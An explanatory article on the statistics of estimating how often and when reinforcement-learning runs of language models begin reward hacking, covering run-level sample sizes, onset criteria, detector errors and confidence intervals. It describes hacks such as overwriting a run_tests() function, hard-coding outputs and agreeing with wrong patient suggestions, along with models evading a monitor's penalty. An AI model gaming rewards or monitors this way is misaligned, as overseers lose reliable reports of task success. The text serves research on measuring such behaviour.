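# Estimating how likely a training run is to start reward hacking, and when, from few runs

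## Why the training run is the unit to count

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns reward through a flaw in the reward, without doing the intended task. It occurs in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program scores a model's attempts at a task and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve large language models at tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming, but the checks often contain loopholes.

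Two training runs with the same set-up can end differently. In one, the model finds a loophole and soon exploits it in nearly every answer. In the other, it keeps solving the problems or starts hacking hundreds of steps later. Measuring directly how likely a run is to start hacking, and when, requires repeated runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports that one run of a small model, with four billion parameters, takes an average of about 49 hours of computing on an Nvidia A100 chip, and larger models take far more. Researchers often have only three to ten runs. Each run produces tens of thousands of scored answers, but the sample size is still the number of runs.

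### How a training run proceeds

A run begins with a starting model, which can already write text and code, and a set of prompts, such as programming problems. At each step, the training program picks a few prompts and samples several answers to each from the model. The reward function, often a program that runs tests, gives each answer a number, its reward. An answer sampled and scored this way is called a rollout. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make high-reward rollouts more likely and low-reward ones less likely, and the next step samples from the updated model. The recipe is everything the developer fixes beforehand (starting model, prompts, reward function, algorithm and settings). A run is one complete execution of a recipe, and its horizon, T, is the number of steps observed.

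In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, in a coding environment with a loophole. The tasks were medium and hard exercises from the programming site LeetCode. Each training step used 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each, 256 in all. A rollout earned a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and a further 3.0 for passing the tests. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. If the model's answer defined its own function with that name, that function replaced the real one. The model could therefore submit a wrong solution, add a run_tests() that returned without checking anything, and receive the full 3.5.

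Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update makes that rollout more or less likely. If all 16 answers to a difficult problem compile but none passes, every reward is 0.5, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes almost nothing to the update. If one of the 16 instead overwrites the tests, the mean is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0.73. That single chance sample then affects the update more than any other in its group, with an advantage of about +3.9 compared with −0.26 for each of the other 15.

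### Hack rate and per-run probability

Two quantities in this field have similar names. The hack rate is the share of one model's rollouts that exploit the flaw, measured either at a given step of a run or, after training, on test problems. The per-run exploit probability, written p, is the probability that a new run of the recipe starts hacking by the horizon, so it describes the recipe rather than a single model.

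The average hack rate across runs and the probability p that a run starts hacking do not determine each other. An average rate of 60% could mean that six runs in ten hacked in every answer and the rest never did (p = 0.6), or that every run hacked in 60% of its answers (p = 1). A developer can train several models and keep a clean one in the first case, but not in the second.

Both kinds of mismatch appeared in preliminary results from the same coding environment, which Wong and colleagues published in December 2025. Without countermeasures, every observed run hacked, yet the trained models exploited the loophole in about 79% of test answers. In another condition, they penalized rollouts that a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy flagged as hacks. The average hack rate was 15%, and one of three runs had hacked. If the other two stayed near zero, the rate in that run must have been about 45%,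 so none of the three models had a rate close to the average. Most runs with countermeasures ended with either no hacking or a hack rate of 40 to 60%.

### Why one run's rollouts are not separate evidence

This clustering arises because the model trains on its own samples. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers, or about one answer every four steps at 256 rollouts a step. Chance determines when the first successful hack appears, on which problem, and alongside how many correct answers. That number matters because a hack's advantage shrinks as more of the other rollouts earn full reward. If k of the 16 rollouts earn full reward and the rest only compile, each rewarded rollout has an advantage of √((16 − k)/k). A hack therefore has an advantage of 3.9 if it is the only rewarded rollout, but 0.9 if eight correct solutions are rewarded too.

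Once an update has made hacking a little more likely, the next batches contain more hacks, and these drive further updates. Deng and colleagues built a simulator on this loop. For every prompt i it keeps a probability of each kind of answer (correct, hacking, other). At each step t it draws a random batch of answers B from the current probabilities S and then updates them by a rule of the form

S(t+1) ∝ α(B(t)) · S(t) + β(B(t)),

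where α strengthens or weakens tendencies that the model already has and β adds new ones. Both depend on the batch, and both carry effects from one prompt to others, so that a hack on one exercise raises the chance of hacks on different exercises. Repeating the simulation from an identical starting state gives a spread of trajectories, because the batches differ. Real runs spread too: the same recipe led to different onsets, and a higher hack rate before training did not reliably mean an earlier onset.

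A rollout at step 150 therefore depends on what happened earlier in its run. If the model found the exploit at step 60, nearly all of the 256 rollouts at step 150 may be hacks, but together they show only that this run has hacked. Even a thousand more rollouts from the same run would not show whether the next run, with different early samples, will find the exploit. The dataset of Deng and colleagues contains more than 19.3 million rollouts but only 325 runs, spread over 33 recipes, or about ten runs per recipe.

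### Ten runs with a thousand answers each

Suppose ten models are trained with the same recipe and each is tested on 1,000 answers. Six hack in 990 answers each, and four never hack. This split is realistic, since Wong and colleagues later saw 60% of their runs hack on an easier set of problems.

Counting answers gives 5,940 hacks in 10,000, a rate of 59.4%. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion gives 0.5 points, so the 95% interval is about 58% to 60%. If the analyst counts runs instead, six of the ten hacked, and the exact binomial 95% interval is about 26% to 88%.

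Only the wide interval reflects the uncertainty about p. Suppose that p is 0.6 and someone trains ten new runs. The chance that exactly six of them hack is 25%. Any other count moves the average over answers by at least ten points, far outside the narrow interval. So the narrow interval would miss the result of a repeat experiment about three times out of four, even when the original estimate is exactly right.

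Statisticians call the narrow analysis pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes it as confusing the number of data points with the number of independent samples. In its example, two rats are drawn from a population whose true mean is 50, and each is measured ten times. Treating the measurements as 20 independent values gives a 95% interval from 32.9 to 40.2, which excludes the true mean. Averaging within each rat and then using the two averages gives an interval from −46.3 to 119.4, which is nearly useless because two rats provide little information about the population. The mistake is common among trained experimenters. *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) examined 200 animal studies in which researchers treated the parents and measured the offspring. It found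 that 22% had replicated the right unit and 46% had not; the rest gave too little information to tell.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how strongly observations cluster. *Analyzing Clustered Data*, a paper whose example is neurons within mice, defines it as

ICC = τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where τ² is the variance between groups and σ² the variance within them. Here the groups are runs. An ICC of zero means that knowing which run an answer came from tells one nothing about the answer, and an ICC of one means that it tells one everything. In the ten-run example τ² is 0.235 and σ² is 0.006, which makes the ICC about 0.975.

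The correction to the sample size follows from the variance of an average. Let there be n runs with m answers each, and let v = τ² + σ² be the variance of a single answer. Two answers from different runs are uncorrelated; two answers from the same run have covariance ICC × v. Adding up all the pairs gives the overall average a variance of

(v / nm) × (1 + (m − 1) × ICC).

With independent answers the second factor would be 1. The clustered sample is thus as informative as a smaller independent sample of size

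n_eff = nm / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC).

This is the effective sample size. *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions*, which deals with isolated heart muscle cells, applies the formula to 10 animals with 20 cells each and an ICC of 0.5. The 200 cells have an effective sample size of about 19. Using 1,000 cells per animal would raise that only to 20, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of animals divided by the ICC. The 10,000 answers from the ten runs above have an effective sample size of 10.3.

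The formula applies to the average hack rate, and extra answers do make that estimate more precise when runs differ little. For the probability p, each run supplies one yes or no whatever the ICC, so extra answers help only to settle whether a borderline run has hacked. Three runs are also too few to estimate the ICC reliably. If all three happen to stay clean, the observed variance between them is zero, and so is the estimated ICC. This would seem to justify counting answers, even though the analyst has not yet seen how the runs vary.

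The 1,000 answers are the right sample only when a developer has finished a run and wants to know how often that particular model hacks. The developer should then count that model's answers and can ignore the other nine runs.

### A significance test across problems

The December 2025 benchmark shows how easily the two levels mix. Wong, Engels and Nanda compared several countermeasures with a baseline of models trained in the same environment without the loophole. Each condition had three runs of 200 steps. They tested the final models on 113 problems, sampling ten answers per problem from each model. For each problem, they averaged a condition's 30 scores (ten from each of three models), then compared conditions with a paired t-test at the 1% significance level.

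A paired t-test of this kind takes the difference d(j) between the two conditions on each problem j, then divides the mean difference by its standard error, sd(d)/√113. That standard error reflects how much the difference varies from problem to problem. It does not account for variation between runs, because the results were averaged over runs before the test.

The test supports the conclusion that, on further problems of the same type, these three trained models would probably keep hacking more (or less) than those three. It doesn't support a conclusion about the countermeasure, which would have to apply to models that nobody has trained yet. Jordan (2018), in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, warns that pseudoreplication can lead researchers to apply a conclusion to the wrong population. Here the 113 problems are a sample from the population of problems, and only the three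 runs are a sample from the population of runs.

If two identical recipes each have p = 0.5, and every run hacks either always or never, three runs of each will produce different numbers of hacked runs 69% of the time. The hack rates will then differ by at least 33 points on practically every problem, and a test across 113 problems will show a highly significant difference even though the recipes are identical. Missing a real difference matters more for this benchmark, which counted a countermeasure as successful if hacking was not significantly above the baseline. A countermeasure that still lets 30% of runs hack has a 34% chance of producing three clean runs and passing.

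The benchmark paper reports the number of hacked runs out of three beside the averages, and warns that a single run would often have been misleading. That count, rather than the significance stars, is the figure to use for estimating p. Later work by the same group bears this out, since one countermeasure that looked successful in three runs ended in hacking in four of ten runs over a longer horizon. In that work, Wong and colleagues also caution, about a separate analysis of individual rollouts, that rollouts from the same run are not independent, so the p-values are approximate.

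### What the probability ranges over

Runs of the same recipe can turn out differently because of randomness in training, and p is a probability over the sources of that randomness.

The most visible source of randomness is the seed, a number that sets the controllable randomness. In the experiments of Wong and colleagues, the seed determined the order of the training data and initialized the software's random number generators. Rollout sampling is also random, since a language model draws each word from a probability distribution. Hardware adds a little noise too. Chips working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. That tiny discrepancy can change one sampled word, after which two runs with the same seed diverge.

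Researchers differ on what they treat as part of the recipe and what they leave to chance. Deng and colleagues count the order of the prompts as part of the recipe, so their repeated runs share an order and differ only in what the model happens to sample. Wong and colleagues reshuffle the data with every seed, which makes p an average over all orders. Suppose half of all orders have p = 0.2 and half have p = 0.8. Ten reshuffled runs would give an estimate of about 0.5, while ten runs on a single order would give about 0.2 or 0.8, with no hint that the other value exists. Order can have a large effect. Deng and colleagues found that hacking began 96.6% later, on average, with four orders chosen with the help of their simulator than with four simpler ones, though the chosen orders were designed to delay hacking and random shuffles may differ less. Trial runs should therefore vary whatever will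 vary in the run being predicted.

The definition of p must also include a horizon, because a run that is clean at step 200 may hack by step 400. So p(400) is at least as large as p(200).

With the recipe and horizon fixed, runs with fresh seeds behave like independent tosses of a coin that lands on "hacked" with probability p. This holds only under conditions much like those Lazic and colleagues set for genuine replicates in biology. The experimenter must assign units to treatments independently, apply the treatment to each unit separately, and keep the units from influencing one another. For training runs, the first condition rules out picking seeds or dropping runs after seeing the results. The second fails when a shared component malfunctions. If all ten runs send their answers to one scoring server, a fault in the server affects every run at once, much as a wrong dose in a shared water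 bottle affects every animal in a cage. The third fails when an experimenter branches several runs from one half-trained model. If that model had already found the exploit, all the branches inherit it, and five branches are closer to one run than to five. The third condition also fails when the experimenter changes the recipe for later runs because of how early ones turned out.

Ten runs from the same starting model do not violate these conditions if the claim is only about that model, because every future run of the recipe will start there too. A broader claim would need more starting models. Lazic and colleagues describe a researcher who tests whether outbred mice are cleverer than inbred mice by using many animals from one strain of each. The hypothesis is about strains, and the experiment has only one strain per side, however many mice it includes. Similarly, ten seeds of Qwen3-4B provide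 only one model for a claim about language models in general, and Wong and colleagues list their use of a single model as a limitation.

Some evidence suggests that the starting model makes a large difference. *Countdown-Code* (2026) put several models through the same training and then measured hacking on HumanEval, a separate set of coding problems. The hack rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after reinforcement learning. The rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 3% just before the reinforcement learning stage to 17% after it. Each figure is the hack rate of a trained model, not the share of runs that hacked, so luck in individual runs may explain part of the gap. Separating the effect of the starting model from luck would require several runs from each of several starting models. For a claim about models in general, the sample size would be the number of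 starting models.

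## Deciding when an exploit has emerged

An analyst needs a rule for deciding which runs hacked. The usual rule defines a run's onset as the first training step at which it meets a criterion for hacking, and counts the run as hacked if its onset comes by the horizon T. The criterion therefore determines both how many runs count as hacked and when they started, so two criteria applied to the same ten runs can give different estimates of p.

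### Candidate criteria

Suppose step t has n rollouts, of which x(t) are hacks and c(t) are correct answers. The hack rate is H(t) = x(t)/n. Some experiments also record a clean reward, which comes from a scorer without the flaw and is not used in training. Let G(t) be the mean trained reward minus the mean clean reward.

| Criterion | Onset | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| First hack | min{t : x(t) ≥ 1} | Dating the discovery of a loophole |
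| Threshold | min{t : H(t) ≥ τ} | Exploits that spread quickly to most answers |
| Hacks outnumber correct answers | min{t : x(t) > c(t)} | Hard tasks, where even a modest hack rate supplies most of the reward |
| Sustained threshold | min{t : H(s) ≥ τ for s = t, …, t + k − 1} | Small or noisy batches |
| Change point | The step u that best divides the run into a low and a high hack rate | Dating an abrupt rise after the run has ended |
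| Divergence | min{t : G(t) ≥ δ} | Exploits that are hard to recognize in a single answer |

The threshold τ should be set at a rate where few runs end up. In the December 2025 benchmark, one group of runs ended at 40 to 60%. A threshold of 0.5 would split that group and give similar runs different labels. A threshold of 0.2 lies in the empty range between that group and the clean runs, so small errors in the measured rate would change few labels.

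Comparing hacks with correct answers can make hacking appear to start later on easier problems. Wong and colleagues, who use this criterion, found that hacking began 70 steps later on average on their easy problem set than on their hard one. But the model solved 49% of the easy set from the start, against 20% of the hard one, so hacks had to become much more common on the easy set before they outnumbered correct answers. The criterion may therefore explain part of the delay, though probably a small part, because hacking usually increases quickly once it starts to spread. Measuring onset with a fixed threshold would show how much of the delay comes from the criterion.

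A change-point fit uses the whole run. For each possible step u, the analyst sets a to the average hack rate before u and b to the average from u onwards, then computes the log-likelihood

ℓ(u) = Σ(t<u) [x(t) log a + (n − x(t)) log(1 − a)] + Σ(t≥u) [x(t) log b + (n − x(t)) log(1 − b)].

The onset is the u with the largest ℓ(u). The fit returns a step for every run, even one whose hack rate only fluctuates around 1%, so the analyst must also require a minimum jump from a to b. The fit needs data from after the onset, so it is no use for stopping a run in progress.

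Divergence between acceptance and correctness can show that training is making exploitation worse, even when the starting model already exploits the flaw. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the flawed checking program accepted 69.5% of a model's test answers before reinforcement learning, although only 30.5% were correct. Accepted but wrong answers, at 39%, already outnumbered correct ones, so a criterion that compares the two would put the onset at step zero. After training with GRPO, acceptance had risen to 99.4% and correctness had fallen to 2.2%, and all five seeds moved the same way. Finding the onset of this divergence requires tracking the gap step by step, because measurements from only the start and end of a run don't show when it began to widen.

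### Discovery and take-off

"Hacking began" can refer to two events: discovery, when the first hack appears among the rollouts, and take-off, when hacking becomes common.

A run is almost certain to discover the run_tests() loophole. The starting model hacks or attempts to hack in 0.09% of rollouts, and at 256 rollouts a step, that rate alone would produce at least one hack or attempt within 20 steps in 99% of runs. If attempts count, a first-hack criterion would therefore put p close to 1 for nearly any recipe, including the easy problem set, on which only 60% of runs went on to hack. The criterion also depends on batch size, because with 1,024 rollouts a step the first hack would come in about a quarter as many steps, even if the model behaved identically.

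A change to the reward can affect take-off without affecting discovery. In an appendix, Wong and colleagues compared their usual all-or-nothing reward for passing the tests with a dense reward proportional to the number of tests passed. Hacking emerged slightly later under the dense reward because the interval between the first hack and the breakout was longer; the first hack itself came no later. The overall delay was not statistically significant, so the result is tentative. A slower take-off is plausible, though, because the first 50 hacks in each run received a lower average advantage under the dense reward.

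In the earlier example of 16 rollouts, one hacked, the other 15 compiled but failed, and the hack had an advantage of 3.9. With a dense reward, those 15 failures might instead differ in score, with five passing no tests, five passing 40% and five passing 80%. The group's mean reward would then be 1.81 and its standard deviation 1.04, so the same hack would have an advantage of only 1.6. Each early hack would therefore push the model less towards hacking.

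The date of emergence also depends on which kind of hack is counted. Deng and colleagues built a second environment, called Lazy, in which code earns full reward if it passes the examples printed in the prompt. Early in training, most answers that passed only the examples were ordinary faulty solutions. Answers that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. An analyst who dated discovery by the first undeserved reward would therefore be dating the appearance of faulty solutions rather than of hard-coding.

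Take-off can also follow soon after discovery. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had language models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with an exploit hidden in the game and a memory that persisted between games. Models often needed several games to find the exploit, but after using it once they almost always used it again. They retained the discovery through this memory, without any training. In reinforcement learning, one hack changes the model's parameters only slightly, so a model can find a loophole and later stop using it.

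### Two definitions for the same coding loophole

Deng and colleagues set the onset at the first step where H(t) ≥ 0.5. If a run never reaches that threshold, they record its onset as T, the last step, so it looks the same as a run that started hacking then. Wong and colleagues count a model as hacking at a given step if hacks outnumber correct answers. They add a second condition, degeneration, which is met when correctness is below half the starting model's rate or below about 6%.

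The two groups also label individual answers differently. Wong and colleagues count an answer as a hack only if it passes the model's own run_tests() and fails the real tests. Deng and colleagues also count failed attempts, as well as correct solutions accompanied by a harmful run_tests(). They call the function harmful if it accepts a trivial placeholder solution, rejects the reference solution, or is strictly weaker than the real tests. The last condition is broad because the real tests typically contain dozens of cases, so a few honest checks by the model could easily be weaker. Their label is narrow in the Lazy environment, where a hack must pass every visible example and fail every hidden test. A hard-coded answer that returns 0 for all other inputs would not count if a single hidden test expected 0.

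These differences can change the label of a whole run. Suppose a batch of 256 has 70 successful hacks, 40 correct answers and 146 plain failures. Hacks outnumber correct answers, but the hack rate is only 27%, so the run counts as hacking under Wong and colleagues' definition but not under Deng and colleagues'. Another batch of 256 might contain 30 successful hacks and 110 correct solutions with a harmful run_tests(). Deng and colleagues would count both groups and put the hack rate at 55%. Under the narrower label, only the 30 successful hacks count, far fewer than the correct solutions. Such mixtures can occur in real runs. When Wong and colleagues removed every successful hack from training, one run still filled up with failed attempts and with correct solutions that overwrote the tests, and hacking then broke out.

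The degeneration condition includes a different kind of failure, which Wong and colleagues found in 12 of 670 training runs. In most of these, a monitor was penalizing the model, and the model drifted towards answers that the monitor didn't penalize, such as a program that only printed "Hello, world!". These runs can reasonably be counted as hacking the monitor. But two of the 12 degenerated under the dense reward, when the answers grew until they hit the length limit, and one of those two could not have exploited the loophole because its version of the environment didn't have one. Degenerate runs should therefore have their own column beside the hacked ones.

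### CHERRL and its range of onsets

Tests can settle whether code works, but many tasks have no such check. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which a language model judge scores open-ended answers against written criteria. Its environment, CHERRL, gives the judge a known bias. A second judge checks each answer for a particular feature, such as self-praise, and adds 0.5 to the score if the feature is present. The score without this bonus is the clean reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on eight combinations of a task and a bias, and hacking appeared in six.

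The paper's criterion requires two signals at once. The first is the gap G(t) between the two rewards. Because the rewards differ only by the bonus, G(t) equals half the share of rollouts that earned the bonus, so the three gap thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 correspond to 16%, 20% and 24% of rollouts. The second signal, M(t), is the percentage of high-scoring rollouts (those with a trained reward of at least 0.99) in which fixed text patterns detect the feature. Its four thresholds are 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. M(t) is undefined at steps with fewer than 20 high-scoring rollouts.

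At each step t, the researchers average each signal over the five steps from t − 2 to t + 2. For each of the 12 threshold pairs, the candidate onset is the first step at which both averages reach their thresholds. The researchers report the most common candidate, taking the earlier one in a tie, and give the earliest and latest candidates as a range.

| Task | Bias | Onset | Range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
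| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 14 |
| Instruction following | Fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 142 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 46 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 6 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 4 |
| Health questions | Reassuring tone | 68 | 68–79 | 11 |

Each of these ranges shows how much the onset of a single run depends on the thresholds. They are not confidence intervals, and another run of the self-praise recipe for health questions could easily start outside 460–466. The reported onset is the earliest candidate in five of the six runs, so it is more like an early warning than a central estimate.

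The width of the range is still informative about how hacking spread. The format bias rewarded answers with a rigid three-part structure, which was hard for Qwen3-4B. When asked for the structure outright, the model produced it in only 66% of trials, compared with at least 95% for the other biases. In training, the share of high-scoring answers with the structure took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, so almost any date in that stretch is defensible. The run with a bias towards particular words also had a wide range, but this was because some answers already contained those words before the model began to exploit them.

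Wang and colleagues checked part of this procedure with a blinded audit. Five of them independently labelled the shortcut as absent, emerging or dominant in 120 answers from four runs, drawn equally from before, around and after the onset. They could not see the training step or the reward. Pairs of labellers agreed 85.1% of the time on average, and all five agreed on 85 of the 120 answers. In 34 of the other 35, the labels differed by only one level. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.897. The audit is good evidence that people can recognize these shortcuts consistently in single answers. It did not test whether step 478 is the right onset, and the researchers describe their onsets as operational references, not human ground truth.

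### Crossings by chance

A criterion applied to each step separately can be met by chance, because H(t) comes from a single batch. For a model with a true hack rate of 0.4, if the 256 rollouts in a batch were independent, the standard error of H(t) would be √(0.4 × 0.6 / 256) = 0.031, and H(t) would reach a threshold of 0.5 in fewer than one step in a thousand.

However, rollouts for the same prompt resemble each other, because a model may hack on the hard problems and solve the easy ones. If the correlation between rollouts for the same prompt is 0.5, 16 rollouts for each of 16 prompts give an effective sample size of 256 / (1 + 15 × 0.5), or about 30. The standard error rises to 0.089, and about 13% of steps cross the threshold by chance.

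In a run whose hack rate is climbing steeply, a false crossing only makes the recorded onset a few steps too early. But if a run levels off at 0.4 and its batches are independent of each other, it has a 75% chance of a false crossing within ten steps and is practically certain to have one within 400. Even with independent rollouts, the chance over 400 steps would be about one in four. A longer horizon would then increase the number of "hacked" runs even though the models' behaviour had not changed.

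Requiring enough consecutive steps above the threshold removes most of these errors. With three steps, the run at 0.4 still has about an even chance of a false onset over 400 steps. With five, the chance is about 1%. The added delay is small. A run that jumps to a true rate of 0.6 and stays there would get an onset about three steps late on average, because an occasional low batch interrupts the sequence. Averaging over several steps has a similar effect. It also helps with the criterion of Wong and colleagues, because one hack is enough to outnumber the correct answers in a batch with no correct answers.

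### Errors in the labels

The measured hack rate also depends on the detector that labels the rollouts. If the detector flags a share s of hacks and a share f of all other answers, the measured rate is

H′ = s × H + f × (1 − H).

False alarms do the most harm when emergence is defined as the first detected hack. With a false-positive rate f of only 0.1%, a detector would flag at least one rollout in 23% of completely clean steps of 256 rollouts. The same error rate hardly matters when emergence is defined as a measured hack rate of 0.5. Missed hacks do more harm to this threshold criterion. If the detector's sensitivity s is below 0.5, the measured rate cannot reach 0.5 even when every answer is a hack, so every run of the recipe will look clean.

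Detector recall can be that low in practice. Wong and colleagues penalized hacking during training using probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In an environment where the model earned reward for inventing facts in biographies, the probe caught 68% of hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking broke out. In the coding environment, one run under a probe penalty never hacked, yet by its end the probe's recall on a fixed set of hacks had fallen from 89% to 48%. Detectors that played no part in training can also become less accurate. In three runs under a penalty from a judge model, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three uninvolved judges fell by 30 to 34%. Checking the detector before training is therefore not enough, and someone should also inspect a sample of answers from late in each run, including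 unflagged ones.

Hacking detectors can also flag incompetence. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a library of about 750 coding problems, each with exploitable checkers and one secure checker. It measures hacking by the gap between the rewards from the two kinds. Many of the apparent hacks were honest but faulty attempts that the exploitable checker passed because it tested too little. Such attempts create a gap before any exploit emerges, and its size can change as the model gets better at programming. Training a few runs with the same weak tests but without the intended loophole would show how much of the gap to subtract.

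At the level of runs, let Se be the chance that a hacked run gets the label "hacked", and Sp the chance that a clean run gets the label "clean". The expected share of runs with the label "hacked" is then

p′ = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

With p = 0.6, Se = 0.8 and Sp = 0.95, this gives p′ = 0.5, so an experiment with ten runs would report one hacked run too few on average. If Se and Sp were known, p = (p′ + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) would correct the bias, but they rarely are with only three to ten runs. Runs of one recipe also tend to produce the same kind of hack, so a detector that misses that kind will mislabel all of them, and training more runs won't help. Missed hacks matter most when the count is zero, because a single one would then change the conclusion.

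Wang and colleagues asked a language model to look for hacking in three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps of a run. This detector missed three of the six hacked runs, which would halve the estimate of p. When 20% of answers show a shortcut, a sample of three contains none of them about half the time. A more elaborate detector, which compared early and late answers and ran its own statistics, found all six onsets with a combined error of 120 steps, 82 of them in the gradual format run. Wang and colleagues tested both detectors only on runs that had hacked, so their results can't be used to estimate Sp.

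### Gaps between checkpoints

Many projects save the model only at intervals and test the saved copies, called checkpoints, afterwards. If the checkpoint at step 100 is clean and the one at step 150 hacks, the onset came after step 100 and no later than step 150. Recording it as step 150 would be 25 steps too late on average, if onsets are spread evenly over the interval. Recording the midpoint would imply more precision than the data support. It is better to record both ends of the interval, because survival analysis can use them directly. Testing only at checkpoints will still miss any hacking that starts and stops between two of them.

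Labelling the training rollouts avoids the gap, because the training program generates them at every step anyway. But the rollouts and later tests can disagree. Wong and colleagues always called the evaluation function run_tests() during training, then gave it one of eleven other names in later tests to check that the model had not simply learned to write that one function. A model that had learned only to write run_tests() would count as hacking by its training rollouts and as clean by the later tests. The rollouts are the right source for determining when hacking began during training.

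### When hacking grows gradually

All these criteria fit best when a run goes from rare to widespread hacking within a few dozen steps. In the medical chat environment of Wong and colleagues, however, the starting model already hacks sometimes, and the rate rises gradually during training. Each patient's question ends with a leading suggestion, which is wrong half the time. The model earns 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for an incorrect answer that agrees with the patient, so the hack is to go along with a wrong suggestion.

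The 0.5 threshold from the coding experiments would make little sense here. Only half of the prompts contain a wrong suggestion, so a model that always agreed with the patient would have a hack rate of about 50%. A threshold should be a fraction of the prompts where the hack is possible.

Even a well-chosen threshold would discard information. Suppose ten runs end with hack rates between 30 and 45%. A threshold of 37% would separate runs at 36 and 38% but group runs at 38 and 45% together. If the final rates follow a normal distribution and the threshold is at its centre, yes-or-no labels retain about 64% of the information about the average rate, equivalent to having six or seven runs instead of ten. A threshold further from the centre retains less. Wong and colleagues therefore compare average hack rates after training in this environment, and use the percentage of hacked runs only for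 the coding one. Where timing matters, the onset can be defined as the step at which a run's hack rate has risen by a fixed amount above its starting level.

### Fixing the criterion in advance

The analyst should write down the criterion before training the runs used for the estimate. It should specify how answers are labelled, the threshold and any smoothing, where the answers come from, and the horizon. Pilot runs or published curves from a similar environment can guide the choice. For an abrupt exploit in code, a sensible main criterion is that the hack rate stays above a threshold for five consecutive steps, with the threshold set in the gap between the hack rates of clean and hacked runs. The analyst should record first hacks and degenerate runs in separate columns.

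The results should then include the count under a few other thresholds, as CHERRL does for dates. Suppose that three of ten runs stay below 2%, three level off at 30%, 45% and 55%, and four exceed 90%. The number of hacked runs is seven with a threshold of 20%, five with 50% and four with 80%. Readers who see all three counts know that three runs are borderline. If the analyst instead picks one threshold after looking at the curves, the estimate of p can be anything from 0.4 to 0.7.

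## Confidence intervals from three to ten runs

After every run is labeled, the data consist of the number of runs, n, and the number that hacked, k. The natural estimate of p is k/n, but with so few runs it can be far from the true value. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for p. Statisticians have proposed many formulas for this interval, and with three to ten runs they give noticeably different results.

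### The binomial model

Suppose that each run hacks with the same probability p, that the runs are independent, and that the experimenter fixed n beforehand. The chance of exactly k hacked runs is then

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This is the binomial distribution. With p = 0.6 and five runs, the most likely count is three, but its chance is only 35%. The standard deviation of k/n is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.22 for five runs and 0.15 for ten.

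Fixing n in advance matters because a researcher who keeps starting new runs until one hacks will always finish with k = 1, whatever p is. Wong and colleagues include degenerate runs in their count, so an interval computed from it applies to the chance that a run either hacks or becomes degenerate.

A method for computing confidence intervals assigns a lower limit L(k) and an upper limit U(k) to each possible count. Its coverage at a given p is the chance that the experiment produces a count whose interval contains p:

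coverage(p) = sum of P(k) over all k with L(k) ≤ p ≤ U(k).

A 95% confidence interval method should have 95% coverage, meaning that over many repeated experiments, 95% of the intervals it produces would contain p. This doesn't mean that p has a 95% chance of lying in any particular interval. Assigning that probability would require a Bayesian analysis.

### Why the textbook interval fails

Introductory courses teach the Wald interval. It treats k/n as normally distributed and estimates the standard deviation from the data. With p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

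p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

If none of five runs hacked, p̂ is 0, the square root is 0, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. Taken literally, that interval would mean that the recipe never hacks. If three out of three runs hacked, the interval would run from 1 to 1, meaning that the recipe always hacks. One hacked run out of five gives an interval from −0.15 to 0.55, which includes negative probabilities.

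A common rule of thumb, discussed by McGrath and Burke (2023) in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, allows the normal approximation when np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5. With ten runs, only p = 0.5 meets this condition, and with fewer runs no value of p does. Such rules are unreliable even in large samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) found in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the Wald interval's coverage is erratic far more often than statisticians had assumed. In one of their examples, which Cameron (2010) repeats in *On the Estimation of Confidence Intervals for Binomial Population Proportions in Astronomy*, p is 0.005 and coverage climbs towards 95% as the sample grows, then drops to 79% when n reaches 592.

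### Five better intervals

The **Clopper-Pearson** interval, from 1934, keeps every value of p that the data do not contradict. A value is too low if it would give k or more hacked runs with a chance below 2.5%, and too high if it would give k or fewer with a chance below 2.5%. The limits are therefore the solutions of

P(K ≥ k | p = L) = 0.025 and P(K ≤ k | p = U) = 0.025,

with L = 0 when k = 0 and U = 1 when k = n. Software finds them as quantiles of the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1:

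L = B(0.025; k, n − k + 1), U = B(0.975; k + 1, n − k).

Here B(q; a, b) is the value below which a fraction q of the Beta(a, b) distribution lies. In Python, scipy.stats.beta.ppf(q, a, b) computes it.

The **Wilson** interval, from 1927, uses the same normal approximation as Wald but calculates the standard deviation from the value of p under consideration. It keeps every p that satisfies

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² p(1 − p)/n.

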